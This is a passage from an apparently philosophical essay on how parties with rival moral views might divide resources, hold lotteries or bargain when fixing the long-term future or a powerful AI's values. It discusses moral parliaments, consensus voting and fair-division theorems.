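Proportional division can also be wasteful. In another of Kaczmarek and colleagues' examples, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, which opposes bringing new people into existence. Funding a fertility programme is worth 10 on the first theory and −10 on the second, and funding contraception is worth the reverse. If she splits her money between the two, the effects cancel out and the result is worth 0 on both theories. A coin toss between the programmes also has an expected value of 0 on both. But spending everything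 on bed nets against malaria is worth 3 on both theories, so the theories' representatives agree to do that, although neither would have chosen it alone.

Ord gives a similar example with two real donors in mind. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Each would do better by their own standards if both gave the money to Oxfam instead. Before the 2012 US presidential election, the website Repledge planned to match Republican donations against Democratic ones in this way and send the money to charity, but it closed before any swaps took place.

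### Protection against moral error

A lottery may give the whole future to a mistaken value system. Suppose that either P's values or Q's are correct, with equal probability, and that a future run on the wrong values is worthless. If P and Q toss a coin for control of the future, there is a 50% chance that all of it will be worthless, whereas dividing it equally guarantees that half of it will be good.

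Expected-value reasoning doesn't favour dividing the future over holding a lottery when value is proportional to resources, because half of a perfect future is then worth exactly as much as an even chance of a whole one. If there are a hundred value systems and one is correct, division gives the correct one 1 per cent of the resources, and a lottery gives it a 1 per cent chance of everything. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) observes that slightly increasing the share held by better moral views would slightly increase the value of a divided future. In a lottery, slightly increasing their odds would have the same expected benefit.

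Kaczmarek and colleagues retell a well-known puzzle that seems to favour caution. A hundred miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and a rescuer who doesn't know which can block one shaft against a flood. Blocking the right shaft saves all 100, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves 90. The rescuer should block neither, even though one of the other options is certain to save more people, because a guess saves only 50 on average. If blocking neither also saved only 50, it would have no advantage in expected lives saved.

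Dividing resources can also be better than flipping a coin for all of them when value isn't proportional to resources. If half the resources were enough to achieve 80 per cent of what matters on the correct view, an even division would be worth 0.8, while the coin flip would have an expected value of only 0.5. Division sacrifices the least value when one of the views is easily satisfied. A designer who can't decide between common-sense ethics and total utilitarianism could give the first the Milky Way and the second everything else. The future would then be nearly as good as possible whichever view was correct. Forethought recommends giving a small share of resources to easily satisfied views for this reason. If value on the correct view rises more than proportionally with resources, however, the coin flip has the higher expected value. A designer could also be averse to moral risk itself,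 but would then have to give up the risk neutrality that the calculation assumes.

A divided future might also let a side correct its mistakes. Suppose the side with the wrong values has a one in five chance of later adopting the right ones because it can see how the other side lives and hear its arguments. The expected value of an even division then rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A coin toss offers no such chance if the winner, acting on its values, leaves nobody to argue for the loser's.

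The calculation assumes that people are more likely to be persuaded of the truth than of a mistake. Forethought questions this because people who suspect that the correct moral view would motivate them to act against their interests may choose not to learn about it. Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, a paper arguing that markets and democracy should govern the far future, reply that people who isolate themselves to avoid unwelcome ideas are less likely to spread their own. They acknowledge that this reply works only if open debate favours true ideas over merely catchy ones.

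A compromise offers this benefit only if it can be revised, because a permanent division would preserve P's mistakes in one region and Q's in the other. Goldstein and Salib praise democracy because voters can remove bad rulers and reverse bad policies. Others have suggested that groups with different values could make a bargain permanent by building its terms into the goals of AI systems. Goldstein and Salib question why the groups would want such a strong and lasting commitment when contracts, elections and laws offer weaker ones.

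The correct values may also belong to neither party. Ord points out that a trade is guaranteed to improve things only by the standards of the people who make it, and could make things worse by a moral standard that nobody holds. Ord thinks this is unlikely because people's moral views probably cluster near the truth. Forethought argues that including more people in the bargain makes it more likely that one of them holds the correct view. This supports including more parties whether they divide the future or draw lots for it.

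### Dworkin's objection to checkerboard laws

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked one kind of compromise in *Law's Empire* (1986). A legislature divided over abortion might allow it for some women and forbid it for others, depending on their date of birth. Each side would get part of what it wants, but Dworkin thought people would prefer either side's law to this "checkerboard". According to Marmor's *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?* (2004), Dworkin objects that such a law lacks integrity because no single moral agent could justify all of it.

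A divided future is open to the same complaint. Two identical beings could be treated completely differently because one is in P's region and the other in Q's, and neither party believes that both treatments are right. If P and Q feel as Dworkin expected, each would rather see the other win outright than divide the future. Then k is negative, and both prefer the coin flip by a wide margin.

Marmor's simpler objection to the abortion law is that a woman's birthday has nothing to do with whether she should be allowed an abortion. Arbitrary lines are acceptable when there is a good reason to draw a line somewhere, as with a birth-date cutoff for voting in the next election. Westmoreland, in an article on Dworkin's theory of law, also rejects the claim that only integrity can explain what is wrong with checkerboard laws.

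Marmor goes further and denies that moral coherence in legislation is an ideal at all. Reasonable people hold conflicting moral doctrines, and a state that made all its laws fit one doctrine would impose it on everyone else. The most coherent future available to P and Q would run entirely on one party's values, so Marmor's argument also counts against giving either of them everything.

If people can choose their region and move freely, the border between P's region and Q's is more like the voting age than the birthday. There is a good reason to treat people in the two regions differently, because they live under values they have accepted. But animals can't choose their region, and neither can people or digital minds created there, so the side they come into existence on is as arbitrary as a birthday. A blended future has no such border, although it may still rest on a mixture of principles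 that nobody fully accepts.

### Atrocities in another party's region

So far, each party has placed no value on the other's region, but it could consider that region much worse than nothing. If deep ecologists filled half the galaxy with wild animals, animal welfarists might see suffering on an enormous scale. *Beyond Existential Risk* warns that when some groups produce bad things, the future as a whole may be worse than nothing even if other groups do very well. This is most likely if there is a limit to how good a future can be but no limit to how bad it can be.

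Replacing the division with a coin toss wouldn't necessarily help. Let P value its own ideal at 1 and Q's at −3. If value is proportional to resources, P values both an even division and a fair coin toss at −1. The division makes half the future good and half terrible, while the toss gives an even chance of no atrocities and an even chance of twice as many. P would strictly prefer the toss only if the first atrocities counted most, so that a half-terrible future was nearly as bad as a wholly terrible one. If atrocities became disproportionately worse as their scale grew, P would prefer the division.

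The parties can often do better by restricting what happens in each region. Perhaps Q can give up the practices P considers atrocious and lose only a tenth of its region's value. P might offer Q 60 per cent of the resources in return. Q then gets 0.54 instead of 0.5, and P gets 0.4 instead of −1, assuming the rest of what Q does has zero value to P. Forethought expects deals like this to help digital beings. Even if most people care little about their welfare, a minority who care a great deal could trade resources for improvements that take almost nothing from the majority.

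Ord notes that such payments might lead someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat to start doing so in the hope of being paid to stop. Threats are also a risk to any bargain. A rule that binds everyone in advance would avoid repeated payments. In Goldstein and Salib's vision of the far future, large parts of the settled universe agree on basic constitutional rules, while planets otherwise govern themselves in very different ways. However, they expect rules that cover more territory to be less demanding, so the broadest might ban only what nearly everyone already considers atrocious.

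When one party most values what the other most abhors, any restriction that would satisfy the second requires a large sacrifice from the first. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Ned Hettinger's view that respecting nature includes respecting the painful killings by which some animals feed on others. An ecologist who agrees wouldn't be satisfied with robots or painless simulations. If the welfarists still find the ecologists' region abhorrent after every restriction the ecologists would accept, a division offers the welfarists no more on average than a coin flip.

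### Rival views about the same thing

People with similar values can have less to trade than people with very different ones. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob worship different deities, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob could each probably make a better deal with Claudia than with each other, because she doesn't mind which deity they worship. Forethought calls this a "narcissism of small differences".

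The same problem could arise between people who agree on almost everything. Two classical utilitarians may agree that only pleasure matters but disagree about which experiences are best, or which kinds of brain or computer produce the most pleasure from a given amount of energy. Each wants all the resources and thinks the other would waste them. If value is proportional to resources, an even division is again no better for them than a coin flip. Forethought thinks that large gains from trade are especially unlikely between views like these.

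Goldstein and Salib object that this treats the total amount of resources as fixed. One civilisation might specialise in propulsion and another in converting matter into computers. By sharing their results, both could expand sooner and end up with more, because every year of delay puts more of the universe permanently out of reach. They could benefit even if one civilisation was better at everything, as long as each specialised where it had a comparative advantage. New inventions could also help both get more from the resources they already had.

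If cooperation increased the usable resources by a tenth, an even division would be worth 0.55 to each party, where 1 is the value of what one party could have achieved alone. But the parties could also develop the technology together and then toss a coin for the larger total, which would be worth the same 0.55 to each on average. Division has an advantage only if the cooperation has to continue after the draw, when the loser would have no reason to take part. Even then, a sufficiently capable AI might do all the research for the winner, who would gain little from a partner.

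### Shared goods that nobody pays for

A divided future can also be worse for everyone than a compromise when they all value the same thing a little. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy and can fill it with either simulations of themselves or something they all value, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1,000, a galaxy of the shared good at 1, and other people's simulations at practically nothing. If they all act separately, each chooses simulations and gets 1,000. If they all agree to produce the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies of it, worth 1,000,000, or a thousand times as much.

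A lottery for all the galaxies would be equally wasteful. The winner would fill a million galaxies with simulations worth 1,000 million to them, but each person has only a one in a million chance of winning. Each person's expected value is therefore 1,000, the same as from dividing the galaxies. Both options are far worse than a compromise in which everyone gives up their favourite use of the resources for something they all value.

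Getting people to contribute is difficult. Once the others have switched, any one owner can gain 1,000 by switching back to simulations and lose only 1. Forethought had hoped that advanced AI would make voluntary contracts work but found the problem surprisingly hard to solve. People might even alter their own minds to stop valuing the shared good, so that nobody could expect them to contribute to it. Forethought is more optimistic about governments that tax everyone and let people vote on which shared goods to fund.

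Goldstein and Salib give a reason to expect democracies to provide public goods. An elected leader needs the support of a large part of the population, and pleasing that many people costs less with public goods than with private favours. They also warn that digital voters could undermine this system, since whoever could afford the most computing power might be able to create the most votes.

Unlike a million separate owners, parties who settle an AI's values in a single agreement can instruct the AI to use every galaxy for the shared good. If it carries out the instruction, no party gets the chance to switch back. The objection therefore applies mainly to compromises that divide the resources and let each party decide separately how to use its share.

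Even parties who can coordinate won't necessarily choose the most widely shared good. In another of Forethought's examples, nationalists value a unit spent on their nation at 0.01 and a unit spent on something everyone values at 0.0001. If a billion nationalists pool their resources for the nation, each gets 10 million units of value for every unit they each contribute. Cooperating with all 10 billion people on the universal good would give each only 1 million. People may also spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goods regardless of how much those goods achieve, as many donors seem to do today. If so, better coordination wouldn't increase what they spend.

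Separate ownership can even be worse than a lottery. Forethought notes that satisfying one person's private wants takes fewer resources than satisfying a million people's, so a single owner may spend more on shared goods than a million owners who don't coordinate. Suppose a million people each want only half a galaxy of simulations. If they divide a million galaxies equally, each person fills half a galaxy with simulations and spends the other half on the shared good, which gives everyone a total value of about 500,000. If one person wins all the galaxies, they use half of one for simulations and spend the other 999,999.5 on the shared good. The lottery is then worth almost 1,000,000 to everyone, including the losers.

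## The case for bargaining under a lottery that is never drawn

Suppose P has 60 per cent of the bargaining weight, Q has 40 per cent, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to each. If the side with more weight gets its way, P can have its ideal future, worth 1, and has no reason to accept the compromise. If a lottery weighted 60 to 40 would decide instead, P expects only 0.6 and Q only 0.4, so both prefer the compromise and agree to it without drawing lots.

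Some philosophers propose that the parties bargain as if a weighted lottery would decide the outcome, but that whoever carries out the result never run the lottery. They hope this will keep the incentive to compromise without leaving the decision to chance.

### The moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 as a way for one person to act while undecided between moral theories, and sketched it publicly in 2009. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets it out more fully. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it, so a theory held with 30 per cent confidence gets 30 seats out of 100. Before voting, the delegates may trade votes, propose new options and make deals. Each option then has a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.

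Under ordinary majority voting, 51 delegates can ignore the other 49. Under the lottery, those 49 votes carry a 49 per cent chance of a result the majority may detest, so the majority has a reason to offer concessions in return for them, and even a delegation of ten can bargain.

Newberry and Ord accept that an actual draw would sometimes select an option that almost every delegate rejects, and that a lottery that looked attractive beforehand may then look much worse. They therefore have the delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Bostrom's sketch already included this pretence.

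Newberry and Ord illustrate the parliament with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. Forty delegates count only human welfare and favour the pie, which Kira would enjoy most. Thirty count the welfare of pigs but not of clams, and favour the linguine. Ten count all animals and favour the curry. The other twenty hold only that eating pork is forbidden. They think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

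The example alone does not support that verdict. Kira would enjoy the curry least, so the forty would be trading a 40 per cent chance of their best result for the certainty of their worst. They would do this only in return for votes on another decision that mattered more to them. Newberry and Ord allow such trades when the parliament considers several decisions together, but if it settles one dinner at a time, the forty have no reason to concede.

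### Lottery tickets for moral theories

Kaczmarek and colleagues use a similar lottery for choices that dividing money can't settle. In their case "Mining Safari", a flood threatens ten giraffes in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. A rescuer can block either shaft and save all the animals in it, but then all the animals in the other die. Blocking neither saves some of each. The rescuer is equally confident in Peter Singer's utilitarianism, which values a canary's life as highly as a giraffe's, and in a view of Shelly Kagan's, which values it a quarter as much.

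| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Splitting the bricks equally, as Jane splits her fortune, would be the worst choice on both views, because loose debris would make the flood deadlier and kill every animal. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead give each theory's representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to the rescuer's confidence in that theory. The winner decides what the rescuer does, but the representatives may first make contracts about what each will do if they win.

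Without a contract, each would block the shaft that their own theory favours. Singer's representative then expects

(0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 20) = 15,

and Kagan's expects

(0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 5) = 7.5.

If they agree to block neither shaft whoever wins, they get 16 and 8. Both gain, so they sign the contract, and the rescuer blocks neither shaft. In terms of P and Q, this is a compromise at k = 0.6, since 16 is six tenths of the way from 10 to 20 and 8 is six tenths of the way from 5 to 10. (The case has six giraffes and twelve canaries surviving when the rescuer blocks neither shaft, which would actually score 18 and 9. The contract would then be better still.)

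The lottery serves as the disagreement point here, one of several that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider.

In "Trolley", the representatives have nothing to trade. A runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless someone pushes George, who is wearing a heavy backpack, into its path, which would kill him but stop the trolley. The person deciding has 10 per cent confidence in a theory that requires the push and 90 per cent in one that forbids it. Under the second theory, even a halfway measure, such as dangling George's legs over the track to save one of the strangers, would violate his rights. One representative wants to maximise the chance of a push and the other wants to minimise it, so they sign no contract, and George has a 10 per cent chance of dying.

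Kaczmarek and colleagues offer two ways to reach a decision. The person can draw the lot and push George if the 10 per cent theory wins. Newberry and Ord would object that what someone may do shouldn't depend on a random process, and that it is hard to see how a draw could make killing George appropriate when the person is 90 per cent confident that it is wrong. Alternatively, the representatives can bargain as if the lot were real, and the person then takes the option it would have been most likely to select, which means George is not pushed. If several options tie for most likely, the person may choose any of them.

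One of the three colleagues finds the draw in Trolley intuitively plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They leave open which answer is better, but they defend the answer without a draw against the complaint that it is ad hoc. They argue that a theory of moral uncertainty exists to recommend a concrete plan of action, and that a draw doesn't provide one. This defence is weak, because "draw a lot with these odds and do what it selects" is a plan that anyone could follow.

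A better defence is available when the weights measure confidence. If the person is right to be 90 per cent confident in the theory that forbids the push, following it gives a 90 per cent chance of acting on the correct theory. Drawing the lot gives only

(0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82.

This reasoning doesn't apply to a bargain between people. If 60 per cent of the population supports P, that doesn't mean P's values have a 60 per cent chance of being correct. Q's supporters may also have a claim to influence even if they are probably mistaken.

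### When the parties find no compromise

Taking the most likely option can leave a large minority with nothing, which proportional chances were supposed to prevent. If P has 51 per cent of the weight, Q has 49 per cent, and no compromise is available, a real lottery is worth 0.49 to Q, but a lottery that is never drawn is worth nothing to Q because P is certain to get its ideal.

The pretence can also leave Q worse off than necessary. Suppose a compromise is worth 0.45 to each party. P expects 0.51 from the lottery and Q expects 0.49, so both turn the compromise down. But Q never had a chance of winning, so it gets 0 instead of 0.45, and P gets 1.

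Newberry and Ord seem to want the parliament to choose compromises of this sort. They describe two options, each excellent on one theory and barely conscionable on the other, and suggest that almost any option in between would be more appropriate, including those below the straight line between the two extremes. They see it as an advantage of the parliament that some versions could select an option below that line, which maximising expected choiceworthiness, like maximising any weighted sum, never does. Their preferred version could not, at least when the person has equal confidence in two theories and the delegates rank lotteries by average utility. At k = 0.4, each delegation would hold out for a lottery worth 0.5, and a tied vote would then allow the person to pick either extreme without tossing a coin.

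The final step can also change the result abruptly. Let k be 0.7 again, and let P have 78 per cent of the weight. P won't accept the compromise outright, since its ticket is worth 0.78. Kaczmarek and colleagues use a Nash product without weights, because the tickets already reflect them, so the bargain maximises

(P's utility − 0.78) × (Q's utility − 0.22).

If contracts may include further draws, the best bargain is a 52 per cent chance of the compromise and a 48 per cent chance of P's ideal. The compromise is likelier, so it is adopted without a draw and the parties get 0.7 each, which is less than P would have expected without any contract. If P's weight rises by two percentage points, to 80 per cent, the odds reverse: P gets everything, and Q loses the whole value of the compromise. With a real draw, Q's expected value would have fallen only from about 0.37 to 0.33.

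Deciding by the number of votes has another drawback, which Newberry and Ord call a major theoretical problem. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates. One ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A parliament that faced these choices one at a time could replace A with C, C with B, and then B with A, returning to where it started. It could also make a series of decisions that every theory considers worse than some other series. Settling everything in a single vote would avoid this, but Newberry and Ord think it would be too complex to give much practical guidance.

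### Parties who know that nobody will draw lots

The pretence works only if the parties believe it. In the opening example, P accepted 0.7 because it expected 0.6 from the lottery. If P knows that the side with more weight will win any vote, it expects 1 and refuses 0.7. Newberry and Ord concede that members of a real parliament would see through the deception, at least over time, but reply that the delegates in a moral parliament are imaginary, so whoever imagines them can stipulate that they don't know about it.

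The designers of an AI could make the same stipulation if they only simulate the bargain. But it fits awkwardly with some reasons for simulating one. Yudkowsky's proposal, for example, is based on what people would want if they knew more. Delegates who knew more would presumably learn how the vote really works, so the designers would have to hide this one fact while informing them about everything else.

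The real people whom the delegates represent would also have to accept the procedure. P's supporters could work out that the pretence gives them 0.7, whereas an open vote would give them 1. They might accept it out of fairness, or because they agreed to it before they knew that they would be the larger side. Q's supporters could see that their delegates had bargained hard by relying on a chance that didn't exist. If the designers kept the rule secret to avoid these objections, they would be deceiving the supporters as well as the imaginary delegates.

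### A real lottery that the parties have reason to avoid

Designers can avoid the deception by making the lottery real and relying on the parties to agree before the draw. *Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) proposes a voting method of this kind. Each voter submits two ballots, one naming a possible consensus option and one naming the voter's favourite. If every consensus ballot names the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, the option on a randomly drawn favourite ballot wins.

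In their example, six members of a group of ten favour option A, which is the status quo, and four favour option B. All ten like option C almost as much as their favourite. If failing to agree leads to a majority vote or preserves the status quo, the six will block C, because they get A either way. Under the random ballot, blocking C leads to a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of B. If C is worth 0.9 to everyone, blocking it would leave the six with an expected value of 0.6 and the four with 0.4, so all ten name C and nobody needs to draw a ballot.

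Heitzig and Simmons prove that agreements like this are stable. If nobody prefers the lottery to C, and no other option or lottery would be better for some voters and no worse for the rest, then no group of voters can change its ballots to benefit one member without harming another. The proof doesn't require everyone to rank lotteries by average utility, and people who dislike gambling have more reason to agree. But the voters need to communicate, because if several of them name different options, no single voter can create a consensus by switching, and the group can get stuck with the lottery even though everyone would prefer C.

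One stubborn voter can also force a draw, but a variant of the method lets the other voters still compromise. Suppose the ten voters can also choose D, the status quo plus some money to compensate those who wanted change. Nine of them prefer both C and D to the random ballot, and the tenth does not. Each of the nine agrees to support a compromise if 90 per cent of the voters do so. Six of them name D and three name C, while the tenth holds out for B. The result is a 60 per cent chance of D, a 30 per cent chance of C and a 10 per cent chance of B.

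*Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) builds such conditions into a method called MaxParC. A voter who rates an option at 13 promises to approve it if fewer than 13 per cent of voters withhold their approval. These conditions prevent a faction from gaining by saving its votes for its favourite while others support the compromise, because its withdrawal causes the others to withdraw as well.

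In nearly three million simulated decisions, MaxParC made one option certain to win only about 19 per cent of the time. The simulated groups varied widely, and many of them may have had no option that everyone liked. Still, designers who adopt a real lottery hoping never to use it should expect to use it sometimes. If they would refuse to hold the draw, the parties may foresee this and lose their incentive to compromise, just as they would with a pretended lottery.

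Heitzig and colleagues intend their methods for choices that a group makes regularly, where luck evens out over time. They don't recommend them for momentous decisions, and they note that few people would elect a government by flipping a coin. They also warn that a stubborn faction keeps a small chance of getting an extreme result, so the ballot should exclude options that violate basic rights. Fixing the values of a very powerful AI is about as momentous as a decision can be, and the parties may make it only once.

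Larger parties may not agree to a real lottery. Heitzig and colleagues had 616 people vote in groups of five on how to divide money, using both MaxParC and ordinary plurality voting. The participants then chose between the two methods, and about a third chose MaxParC. Those whose position put them in the majority more often were significantly more likely to choose plurality voting. P, with 60 per cent of the weight, would have the same reason to object to a real lottery as to the pretence.

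### Making concessions pay without a lottery

In *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, Echenique and Núñez (2026) give two parties a reason to concede that doesn't involve chance. One party offers a set of options. The other either picks one, which ends the bargaining, or offers a new set at least as large, from which the first party must pick.

Suppose the possible agreements lie on a line from 0, P's ideal, to 1, Q's ideal, and each party wants the result as close to its own end as possible. If P offers only the stretch from 0 to 0.3, Q will reject it and offer an equally long stretch from 0.7 to 1, from which P would pick 0.7. If P instead offers the stretch from 0 to 0.5, Q can pick 0.5 and couldn't do better by rejecting the offer, since P would pick 0.5 from the stretch between 0.5 and 1. P therefore makes the larger offer, and Q picks the midpoint.

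Echenique and Núñez measure how well a party does by the share of all options that it considers no better than the result. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, parties who reason correctly about each other's choices will reach the result that makes the worse-off party do as well as possible by this measure. Each then gets something at least as good as half of the options. Whoever runs the procedure doesn't need to know what the parties want or to deceive them.

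The procedure can still end in a lottery if lotteries are among the options. In one of their examples, two parties choose among all lotteries over three outcomes. Each party has a different favourite, and both value the third outcome less than half as much as their favourite, like a compromise at k = 0.4. The parties agree on a lottery between the two favourites and give the compromise no chance. If they want a sure result, they have to exclude lotteries from the options at the start.

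It also has limits that matter for AI values. It works for only two parties and needs a continuous range of options, so it can't help with a choice like Trolley. It doesn't yet allow either party to walk away, and Echenique and Núñez leave experiments with real people to future work. The most serious difficulty is how to measure the size of an offer. They prove that, with a suitable measure, almost any efficient agreement can count as the compromise, as long as it gives neither party its ideal. A stretch of a line has an obvious length, but there is no obvious way to compare the sizes of two sets of possible futures, and whoever chose the measure would largely choose the outcome.

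## How value grows with the share of resources

How much P and Q lose by giving up a lottery depends partly on what each could do with only some of the universe. Let v(s) be a party's utility from certain control of a share s of all resources, with v(0) = 0 and v(1) = 1. For now, suppose the party gets no utility from resources devoted to other values. A lottery that gives it everything with probability s and nothing otherwise has expected utility s, so it prefers the sure share if v(s) is greater than s and the lottery if v(s) is smaller.

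| Shape of v | Sure half of the resources | Even chance of everything | Party prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root, √s | 0.71 | 0.5 | Sure half |
| Linear, s | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| Quadratic, s² | 0.25 | 0.5 | Lottery |

The square-root curve has diminishing returns, since each extra galaxy adds less value than the one before. On such a curve, a sure share is worth more than any lottery with the same average share. With increasing returns, as on the quadratic curve, the sure share is worth less. On a linear curve, the two are always worth the same.

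The difference in value between a sure share of the resources and an equal chance of getting everything is proportionally greatest for small parties. On the square-root curve, a sure tenth of the resources is worth 0.32, more than three times as much as a one-in-ten chance of everything. On the quadratic curve, it is worth 0.01, a tenth as much as that chance.

Because v is a utility, its shape reflects a party's attitude to risk as well as how much the party values resources. A party might think two galaxies are exactly twice as good as one and still have diminishing returns in v, because it dislikes risk.

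If P and Q both have the square-root curve, an even division is a compromise at k = 0.71. If both have the quadratic curve, k is 0.25 and both prefer a coin toss for everything. When their curves differ, they may do best with a mixture of division and lottery. Suppose P has the square-root curve and Q the quadratic one. Giving P 9 per cent of the resources and Q 91 per cent is worth 0.3 to P and 0.83 to Q, because P gets much of its value from a small share while Q needs nearly all the resources to get most of its value. A lottery with a two-thirds chance of that division and a one-third chance of P's ideal is worth 0.53 to P and 0.55 to Q, so both do better than the 0.5 they would each get from the coin toss. A sure division that gave Q the same 0.55 would leave P with only 0.51.

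### An agent who wants one enormous brain

Tomasik thinks returns usually diminish, because a party with limited resources will address its most important concerns first, as the ecologists would save majestic animals before termites. The exception is an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If M is all the matter within reach, a brain made from all of it is worth M², so an even chance of getting it is worth M²/2. A brain made from a guaranteed half is worth (M/2)², or M²/4. The agent therefore prefers the even chance, which is worth twice as much. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare but advises caution about the possibility.

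Even this agent has increasing returns only as long as it can keep enlarging a single brain. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, is 110 million light-years across, so a signal would take at least 110 million years to cross a brain of that size. If the agent decided that such a slow brain was useless and that the largest useful one would fit inside a single star system, it would build many of these smaller brains. Their total value would then grow in proportion to their number, so 500 million star systems would be worth half as much as a billion. An agent can therefore have increasing returns on a small scale and nearly linear returns on the scale that matters for a bargain over the whole future.

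### Replacing a lottery with a sure division

When value is linear, P and Q can replace any lottery over divisions with a guaranteed division that is worth exactly as much to both, even if they value different places differently. This follows from a theorem Aleksei Lyapunov proved in 1940. Theorists of fair division rely heavily on the same theorem to study how people with different tastes can share a cake.

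The theorem has two main conditions. Values must be additive, meaning that two separate regions together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone. They must also be "atomless", meaning that any valuable region can be split into smaller regions that still have some value. Gale (1993) gives an example in which the second condition fails. If everyone wants only the cherry in the middle of the cake, and nobody can cut the cherry, a fair division is impossible.

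Let p(A) and q(A) be the values of a region A to P and Q, with the whole universe worth 1 to each. For any two regions A and B and any chance t, Lyapunov's theorem guarantees that there is a region C with

p(C) = t × p(A) + (1 − t) × p(B) and

q(C) = t × q(A) + (1 − t) × q(B).

Suppose a lottery gives P region A with chance t and region B otherwise, while Q gets whatever is left. By the theorem, there is a region C such that P's average utility is p(C) and Q's is 1 − q(C). If P takes C and Q takes the rest, each gets for certain the utility that the lottery would give them on average. The feasible set is therefore convex even without the lotteries Nash used to make it convex. In a fair coin toss for everything, A is the whole universe and B is nothing, so C is a region that P and Q both value at one half. Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier used the theorem in 1961 to show that any number of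 people can cut a cake into pieces that everyone considers equally good.

The proof starts with shared ownership. If the lottery gives P a 30 per cent chance of some small region, P instead owns 30 per cent of that region for certain. Because values are additive, neither party's total changes. To turn the shared regions into regions with a single owner, the parties cut one of them into three valuable pieces, which is possible because nothing is too big to split. They can then raise P's fraction in some pieces and lower it in others. Keeping both totals the same imposes two conditions, and there are three fractions to adjust, so some adjustment always meets both. The parties can continue it until P owns all or none of one piece.

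*A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) outlines a rigorous version for any number of value measures, based on an arrangement that no such adjustment could change. That arrangement can't contain shared regions, since the parties could always cut up a shared region and adjust it. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz had already used Lyapunov's theorem in *Relations Among Certain Ranges of Vector Measures* (1951) to prove that outright divisions can achieve everything that shared ownership can.

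Diminishing returns violate the additivity condition, but they strengthen the case for division. If P's utility is the square root of p(C), P prefers C to the lottery because C guarantees the amount that the lottery would give on average.

Parties with different tastes can also do better than any lottery between their ideals. *Counterexamples in the Theory of Fair Division* (Hill and Morrison, 2008) gives an example in which one person values only the top half of a square cake and the other only the bottom half. A vertical cut down the middle gives each person exactly half of what they value, which is also the expected value of a coin toss for the whole cake, while a horizontal cut across the middle gives each of them everything they want.

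### Indivisible lumps and awkward borders

*A Unified Theory of Scale* shows what happens without the second condition by dividing a continuous quantity into seven units, each of which must go entirely to one side. Two parties can share seven units in only 128 ways, so the divisions available without a lottery are separate points, and a lottery can reach the gaps between them.

The gaps are small if the lumps are small. *Uniform Roe algebras of uniformly locally finite metric spaces are rigid* (2021), a paper in pure mathematics, proves a bound on them. With two parties, for any lottery there is a sure division whose value to each party is within two lumps' value of the lottery's. If P and Q have to divide a million equally valuable galaxies without splitting any, neither needs to lose more than two millionths of the total value by avoiding lotteries.

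Borders can cause more problems, because Lyapunov's theorem allows P's region to be many scattered pieces. Hill and Morrison describe two people, here called P and Q, dividing a line. P values the first and third quarters at 0.4 each and the other two at 0.1 each, while Q's values are the reverse. If each takes the quarters it prefers, each gets 0.8.

Now suppose each party insists on a connected territory, so they can make only one cut. Cutting in the middle gives each 0.5. Cutting after the first quarter gives P 0.4 and Q 0.9, and cutting after the third gives P 0.9 and Q 0.4. A coin toss between these two lopsided cuts is worth 0.65 to each, more than the middle cut. P and Q therefore gain from a lottery only if they won't accept scattered territories.

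### Side payments

Parties who disagree over something indivisible may be able to avoid a lottery if they both value something else they can divide. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a forum post, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who have 100 tokens to share. Alice can exchange each token for a cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. If they can divide only the tokens, the Nash solution is 50 each, worth 50 cents to Alice and $500 million to Bob. If Bob can also pay Alice, he can take all the tokens, exchange them for $1 billion and give her half the money.

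Both value money linearly, so every dollar Bob gives up is a dollar more for Alice. The Pareto frontier becomes a straight line on which their amounts add to $1 billion. Alice and Bob each value a lottery between two points on this line the same as a certain split between them, so lotteries add nothing. Commenters on the post disputed whether Alice deserves half. One thought an equal split didn't account for how much better Bob is at exchanging tokens. But any other split lies on the same line, so the dispute gives no reason to hold a lottery.

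The same method could settle a dispute over a single place. Suppose P and Q both want our solar system, and each values it as much as 100 distant galaxies. There are 1,000 such galaxies to divide. They could split the galaxies equally and toss a coin for the solar system, which would be worth 550 galaxies to each on average. Or P could take the solar system and 450 galaxies while Q took the other 550, which would give each of them a value of 550 galaxies for certain.

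This works only if the parties have enough of the shared resource. If there are 1,000 galaxies and each party values the solar system as much as 2,000, the party that goes without it can receive at most 1,000 galaxies, while the other gets the equivalent of 2,000. Splitting the galaxies evenly and tossing a coin for the solar system has an expected value of 1,500 galaxies for each party, and no certain division gives both parties that much.

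### Values about the whole universe

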